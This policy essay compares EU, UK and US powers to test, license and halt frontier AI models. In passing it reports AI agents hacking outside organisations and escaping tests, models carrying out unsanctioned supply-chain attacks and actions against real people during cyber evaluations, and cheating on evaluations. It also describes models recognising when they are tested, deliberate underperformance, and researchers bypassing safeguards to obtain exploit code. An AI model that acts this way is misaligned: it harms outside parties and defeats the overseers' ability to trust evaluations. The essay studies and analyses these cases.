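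In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave AISI much more than ordinary query access. According to CyberScoop, the institute received test models with no guardrails, unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models OpenAI uses for safety monitoring. The guidance let testers check whether the safeguards enforced the company's own rules.

Nobody has settled how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI also expects outside evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated.

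### An evaluation under Article 92

The EU AI Act gives a regulator most of this access by law. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to open an evaluation after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The office can check a developer's compliance if a formal information request has not produced enough to decide the matter. It can also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, without first having to try an information request.

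Before asking for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This is the article's closest equivalent to staff interviews, but it does not let officials choose which employees they talk to. If the Commission requests access, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the deadline, and the fines for refusal.

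Detailed rules followed on 20 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which requires the access decision to specify the technical means and conditions of access. The decision may also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't nominally comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise, since many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with a developer. The Commission normally recruits through an open call and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel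 directly. A developer may object in writing that an expert fails the Act's criteria.

The experts may receive source code, weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. Their access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluation, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions in its logs and train the next version to answer them correctly.

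A developer's main right to respond comes late in the process, when the Commission moves towards a fine. The Commission must then send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can read the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts redacted, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file. The regulation provides no hearing on the access decision itself, though a developer can ask for more time.

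The final rules differ only slightly from the draft of March 2026. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final rules give them a week more. The draft also included a power to make developers "disable and remove" logging, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final text uses only "disable", which presumably lets a developer keep its logging software and turn it back on later. Developers had to give access in a timely and effective manner under the draft, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, but must now give it without undue delay and by the deadline.

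The final regulation keeps the most contentious power, employee-level access, but requires any access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had objected that employee-level access would mean something different at each company, and had asked for a standard of necessity and proportionality.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. In May, before its enforcement powers began, it relied on companies to offer access. OpenAI had done so for GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first information requests to 24 August, five days earlier than other accounts do. In November the Commission was still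 asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents and asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations. The Commission may not have been ready to run them, as it was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

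### Testing by agreement

AISI has far more practice at testing models than the Commission. Developers voluntarily give it models before release. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the subjects AISI tests. AISI reports weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back.

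AISI staff told the New York Times, in an article carried by the Indian Express, that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. It took them about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has also published findings unfavourable to developers, such as its September report that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

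The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Donelan's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* sets out a 2024 agreement under which the two countries' institutes would test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* records that Anthropic and OpenAI reported further voluntary work with both bodies in October 2025. RUSI describes CAISI's current mandate as focused on national security. In July 2026 the two institutes found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

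Evaluators can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For closed models, AISI depends on the developer to grant access and to act on its findings. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of exchanges in the Lords, a peer complained that AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released "the model" anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay such launches.

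This doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was wrong to go ahead. AISI finds gaps in every leading model, so if every successful attack on the safeguards blocked a release, no leading model would be released. Under the voluntary system, the developer decides which gaps are serious enough to delay a release. A proposed American law, the AI Security Act, would instead require government review before release.

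### How Washington interrupted British testing

Voluntary access also depends on the developer's home government. In early June 2026, an American executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to RUSI, Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer. The government later lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials wider early access, according to a news item accompanying Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

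In September the restrictions began to affect AISI's work. On the 1st, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it beforehand, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, but that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the White House had by then asked both companies not to share the new models until American authorities had tested them.

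The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports an official's explanation that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

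Testing resumed in October. On the 12th, the British AI minister told Parliament that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with the developers and the US government. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, spoke of working to "retain" access, whereas NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described the evaluations as a reversal of American policy. The announcement named none of the OpenAI or Anthropic models from September, so it doesn't show that AISI received them. Asked how long the arrangement would last, the minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

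A British law requiring the companies to give AISI access would have helped only partly. It would have given them a good reason to decline Washington's request in September, but an export order like the one in June would have forced them to break either American or British law.

### Proposals for a statutory British institute

Peers were already proposing a formal role for AISI when the September interruption began. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Mondaq links them to statutory powers for AISI. One, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would require digital service providers that rely on AI products to follow guidance from AISI and the Information Commission when managing security risks. Baroness Kidron proposed letting AISI or the Commission bring small digital providers that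 pose a disproportionate risk within the law.

These two amendments would give AISI influence over companies that use AI but no right to examine a developer's model. The business committee's proposed legal right of access goes much further. The government's October announcement promised less. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. A week later, the government proposed its own clause on AI incidents, which on its broadest reading might allow compulsory tests.

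Opponents of a power to compel testing fear that developers would keep models out of Britain. Smith cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher EU figure is consistent with stricter law causing more delay. But Britain had no power to compel testing, so other causes must account for much of its 7%. A power that officials use after a model's release also need not delay that release.

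### A model that never leaves the company

A rule that requires testing before release doesn't cover a model that its developer only uses internally, for example to write code and run experiments. Unreleased models can still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raise doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model, but only if the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that an agent attacking another organisation's servers is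 no longer part of an internal process.

If the Act does apply, Article 92 offers the right kind of access. The danger of an internal model depends heavily on what it can reach and who is monitoring it, which a tester could learn from employee-level access and a view of the hosting infrastructure, but not from queries alone. However, the article grants access to the "model concerned", so an order about a product on sale would not clearly cover an unreleased model on the same machines.

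Voluntary testing has sometimes done better here. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to test Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release. AISI has also tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models. But AISI can test a model only if the company volunteers it, and when a model has no release date, there is no obvious time to do so. A statute could set a time by giving officials a right to inspect a model when it first receives broad access to the company's own systems.

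### A model that recognises the test

A model might behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, and test environments seem to contain plenty of clues. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that an agent can recognise its testers, but not that it will behave differently as a result.

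If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model would sabotage 1 in 100 real tasks. In 300 realistic tests, examiners would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the chance falls to about 26%. Running more tests would raise the chance, unless the model recognised every test.

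Testing has remained useful so far even though models can recognize tests, because they still misbehave in them. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains in simulations. Such results are strong evidence that a model can do something harmful, but a test that finds no harmful behavior is weaker evidence that the model is incapable of it. Even if the model doesn't suspect a test, the testers may not have tried hard enough. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that agents succeed at more cyber tasks when evaluators allow them more computation. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* accordingly describes the institute's results as findings from controlled tests, rather than an assessment of real-world risk.

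Deeper access gives examiners some ways to address this problem. With the weights, they can train the model further to see whether a suspiciously poor performance improves, or look for activations that distinguish tests from ordinary work. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform, but none of these techniques yet justifies treating a clean result as proof of safety. Examiners can also use records of real use to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour when nothing suggested it was being tested. Embedded assessors, outside experts working within the developer, are well placed to make that comparison.

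### The risks of giving testers more access

Every extra person or computer with access to a model's weights gives thieves another target, and a government that collected weights from several developers would be an especially attractive one. Even limited access carries risks, because the examiners' precautions may fail. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI changed its protocols. By 1 October AISI had made further security changes but acknowledged that work remained. Private testers have had similar trouble. A headline beside Kelly's article attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular.

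RUSI notes that developers are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it can act against them, whereas AISI can offer free expert testing with no threat of a fine. A legal power can compel developers to give access, but it can't make their engineers volunteer awkward details that the regulator didn't ask about.

Despite these risks, the law should allow more than ordinary queries, because queries can't settle whether a model would still refuse a request after its weights are stolen or whether it is hiding an ability. A sensible compromise would give the authority a right to every level of access but require it to use the lowest level that can answer its question. Examiners could usually study weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy. Article 2 of the EU's procedural rules allows for this, since it requires access to be appropriate and lets the Commission set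 the conditions.

When an authority tests a model on the developer's machines, the developer can learn the tests from its logs. If it switches the logs off, it may not notice a theft or an escaping agent. The authority could keep its own sealed log and let the developer's security staff see it after an alarm. The EU regulation does not require such a log.

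## Permission before release

An inspector who finds a serious fault in an unreleased model prevents harm only if someone then delays the release. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides whether to do so. Lawmakers who want officials to have a say can choose among four rules, which people often lump together as "licensing" in public debate.

| Rule | When the company may release | Who has to show what | If officials are slow |
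|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | once it has filed its details | officials must show that it broke some other rule | the release goes ahead |
| Advance notice | once the notice period ends | officials must find a reason, and a separate legal power, to intervene | the release goes ahead on the announced date |
| Review with a waiting period | once officials finish or their time runs out | officials must find a fault before the deadline | the company waits until the deadline, then releases a model that nobody has fully examined |
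| Licensing | once the authority approves | the company must show that the model meets the standard | the company and its customers wait, with no limit unless the law sets one |

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and the responsible office, short of staff, needs 100 days to examine it. Under registration, the developer can release the model at once. If the law requires 30 days' notice, it can release the model on 31 March. If officials have 30 days to review the model and can extend the review by another 30, they can delay release until 30 April, when the examination will still need 40 more days. Under licensing, the developer must wait until the examination ends on 9 June. When the office is short of staff, a time-limited review therefore delays the developer less than licensing does, but it puts the public at more risk because the model can be released before the examination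 is complete.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. A developer required to prove its model safe might never succeed, because a test that finds no danger is weak evidence of safety. If officials had to prove the model dangerous instead, they might be unable to do so until someone had been hurt. A workable licensing law would therefore require something short of proof, such as passing specified tests.

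### From Mythos to the August framework

In 2026 the American government moved from testing models by invitation to something close to approving them, without a new statute. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials began drafting an executive order. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, and President Trump abandoned a later one in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

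Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, so a bank or power company chosen for early access would wait too, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

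Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later cited the order as barring such requirements, but the clause only means that section 3 does not create a licensing power. It does not affect powers that officials hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

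Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of cyber defenders. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the export-control letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that led it to disable both models for everyone. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, and HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

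The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the directive. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that this amounted to making a cyberweapon operable. According to Sacks, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when it refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the technique as narrow and complains that the government supplied only verbal evidence.

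Anthropic then tried the same task on other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test, whereas Sacks's description includes nothing comparable for them to check.

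In a letter of 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research.

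On 25 June, before that dispute was over, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, and the initial list had 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

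CAISI, the federal testing body, examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, after what Altman described to CNBC as a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had spoken of a green light from the government. A White House official rejected the term, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

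The voluntary framework required by the June order was complete by its August deadline, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not published it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access would restrict internal deployment, which pre-release rules usually do not.

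Officials showed companies the final document at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. In September one source told Axios that the definition of a covered model was essentially the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

### What existing law allows

Two years before these events, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the statutes a president could use to oversee AI without asking Congress, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. For tracking, the president can use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to demand information from industry. The Biden administration did this in 2023 to make developers report on training and safety tests. They concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, though several existing laws could supply parts of one. For instance, emergency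 economic powers allow sanctions, and the government can attach conditions to its own contracts. They rated export controls as likely to see further use.

Export controls let an administration act quickly. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately, without a published rule or a consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Applying the method to a model that people use over the internet was new, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several difficulties with doing so.

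One question is whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the customer abroad receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals.

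Controlling only the weights would fit the statute better, but Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that this would perversely affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, rather than ordinary users, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible on its face. The order's worldwide scope looks like its weakest part. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, but the court may never rule on its legality because Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

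A company that wants to challenge such a letter also has fewer legal grounds than usual. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general federal law on judicial review, so the company must argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

### Whether companies could have refused

Liberal and libertarian critics both see the White House's approach as licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the August framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute describes a licensing system in disguise. Londoño dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration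 approves medicines but considers the White House's approach worse in some respects, since a formal agency must work within limits set by Congress, give public reasons and hear appeals.

The Center for American Progress and Londoño differ on the remedy. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Londoño wants a law confined to significant risks and opposes a general requirement for approval before release.

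The administration says that testing is voluntary, that companies choose their own release dates, and that the June letter was based on evidence about one model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

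That answer is largely a concession to the critics. No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier its main rival had lost its newest products in an evening. Classification adds to the pressure because, as Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. A developer might instead decline and bet that the government will do nothing, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after June.

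The evidence is mixed on whether officials used the pressure for improper reasons. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. On the other hand, the complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, the controls lasted only 18 days, and the White House soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. If the administration had only wanted to punish Anthropic, it would probably have kept the controls longer and done less to OpenAI. But officials never published their reasons, so nobody outside government can rule out a political motive.

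### The case for a statutory licence

A licensing law passed by Congress would avoid many of these faults but would still need a justification. The usual one begins with irreversible harms. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. If an attacker uses a closed model to find a hole in a hospital's software, the attacker still knows about the hole after the company withdraws the model.

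Closed models, though, can be withdrawn quickly. In June, Anthropic received the letter in the early evening and had disabled both models by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order. A power to stop a closed model after release might therefore prevent much of the harm without delaying every launch. The argument that a release cannot be undone is far stronger for open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out. One defence of leaving them out is that open models trail closed ones by some months, so officials who examine the closed ones learn what will soon be freely available. Officials would then have a warning, but the framework would give them no way to delay the open model's release.

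Licensing also depends on useful evidence being available before release. Anthropic reports that American and British officials, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. Three days after the launch, the government acted in response to a narrow method. The earlier testing indicated how hard broad misuse would be, but it could not establish that no one would ever find a gap. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently offer that assurance. If that is right, an authority that required it would be unable to approve any release.

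Someone in government then has to judge the evidence competently and impartially. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the federal testing centre, which has been renamed, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Supporters of that change think it could bring the centre influence and money, but it would also put the people who test models closer to politicians who might want a particular result.

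Political influence is especially worrying here because language models produce speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of its release, or giving early access to one party's national committee and denying it to the other's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. The digital-rights group EFF objects to the controls themselves. It fought export restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s, when courts came to recognise code as speech protected by the First Amendment. EFF argues that the same principle applies to language models. A statute could reduce the danger of political influence by allowing reviewers to consider only the hazards it lists.

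The last assumption is that delay costs less than a mistake. Suppose a 30-day review costs society $20 million a day, a total of $600 million. If a system has a flaw that would cause $100 billion of damage, the review has a 50% chance of catching it. The review is then worth its cost if the chance that the system has such a flaw is above 1.2%. If the review has only a 10% chance of catching the flaw, that threshold rises to 6%. These figures are invented, but they show why a review by a weak agency is hard to justify even when the possible damage is enormous.

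Delay can also reduce security. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps people repair software as well as attack it, and while only officials have the model, defenders can't use it to make repairs. Early access for trusted partners recovers some of this benefit, but only for organisations large enough to be included, which probably excludes a small hospital's software supplier.

A fixed delay is also harder on a company with one product and little cash than on Google. So far, smaller developers have complained mainly about a lack of information. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework published. Many companies with less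 advanced systems would apparently fall outside the framework and avoid the delay. But a company that catches up later will face rules that its established rivals helped to write, which is a common way for regulatory capture to happen.

These arguments make a stronger case for requiring a licence to publish the weights of the most capable models than for requiring one for every frontier release. For closed models, a short review with a firm deadline provides most of the benefit of a licence.

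### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, now before Congress, comes close to that design for closed models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 10 November 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

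The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government failed to complete the review in time, the developer could go ahead.

This is a review with a waiting period, but the recommendations give it some of the force of a licence. The NSA could delay a model's release by at most 60 days if it made no recommendations, but by much longer if it recommended something expensive on the last day. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, which is a fair reason to involve the NSA in questions about cyberweapons. The NSA is a less obvious choice for assessing biological risk. It is also secretive, and the bill would give it considerable power over commercial products.

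Allowing a model to be released once the deadline passes prevents officials from blocking it by doing nothing, but the public bears the risk when the NSA has too few staff. That seems acceptable for a closed model, which the company can still withdraw. For an open-weight model, it would make more sense to bar release until officials approve it, since a release that happened only because the agency was understaffed would be permanent.

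### What separates a licence from pressure

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process it describes as "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for this power only days before Lutnick's letter arrived, and had also asked for protection against political favouritism. Companies can accept a strict rule if they know what it is and can contest its use.

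Published criteria are the hardest part to reconcile with security. Officials have good reason to keep the questions in a cyber benchmark secret, because a developer could train its model on them and an attacker could learn what the government fears. But a law could publish the threshold for review, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the tests for that ability classified. For safeguards, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale that would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on added ability. A government using such a scale might have reached a different answer, but it would have had to explain where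 it disagreed.

Written reasons would have served the same purpose in June. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, so the company had to infer which report had prompted it. An official who must give written reasons also has to check whether rival models can do the same thing. If the reasons depend on secret intelligence, the authority could publish a summary and give the full version to a judge and to company lawyers with security clearance.

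Deadlines need to cover restrictions as well as reviews. The June letter had no end date, and Anthropic got its models back through negotiation. If such an order expired after two weeks unless officials renewed it with new reasons, the government would gain less by holding out for concessions.

The June executive order provides no appeal. Under the standard wording of its closing section, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer cannot invoke it if officials extend a "voluntary" review or refuse a customer. MeriTalk also does not mention an appeal against the NSA's recommendations under the American AI Security Act. An appeal would have to be quick, because a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in the months that ordinary litigation takes.

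Even a well-designed licensing law could fail if officials could bypass it. A president who disliked the outcome of a statutory review could still send an export-control letter the next day. Congress would have to prohibit that, as the FRONTIER Act would by barring restrictions outside its own procedure.

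## Powers to stop a model and to punish breaches

A review before release can miss a danger that appears only once people use a model, or one that arises inside the company before anyone outside has access. An authority can then order the company to stop, which prevents the harm directly. It can also punish the company for breaking a rule, but a penalty comes after the breach, so it prevents harm only if the company expected it and took more care.

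Officials have to show that a company broke a rule before they can penalize it. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would instead require evidence of danger, so a company that had obeyed every rule could still receive one. Nobody can be sure when an order is issued whether the harm would otherwise happen, and a mistaken order costs an innocent company its sales, so the procedure for issuing and challenging orders matters as much as the power to issue them.

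### What stopping a model can mean

An authority could block particular customers or uses and leave the rest of the service running. It could also take the product off sale while the developer's own staff continued to use it. Neither measure would have helped in the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were running in an internal test, so officials would have needed a power over internal use. Halting training keeps a model from gaining new abilities but does not affect copies that already exist.

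The table compares the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the EU rules and an amendment that British MPs proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Only the EU rules are in force.

| Measure | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU rules | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit users or uses | yes | yes | yes | not its main purpose |
| Withdraw the product | yes | yes | yes, from the EU market | yes, where it runs in a British data centre |
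| Halt internal use | yes | only for a system the company also offers to others | doubtful | yes, in a British data centre |
| Halt training | yes | not mentioned | doubtful | yes, in a British data centre |

### A FRONTIER Act order from day to day

Under the July text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". For example, if a developer's new agent started breaking into power companies' control systems, the Secretary could issue a provisional order.

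- Before 1 March, the Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer a chance to fix the problem soon afterwards.
- On 1 March, the order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer.
- By 4 March, four congressional committees must have a copy.
- By 11 March, the developer must ask for a hearing if it wants one.
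- By 10 April, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide, if the request arrived on the last day.
- On 15 April, 45 days after service, the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- On 9 July, a final order dated 10 April lapses unless the Secretary renews it.

A developer can speed this up by applying early. If it applies on 2 March, the Secretary must decide by 1 April, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. If the developer never applies, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days end.

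A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. For a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must also apply them and attach the results. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding on the facts at that time, but the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The Secretary can't avoid the requirements for a final order by issuing repeated provisional orders, because a repeat order requires materially different facts.

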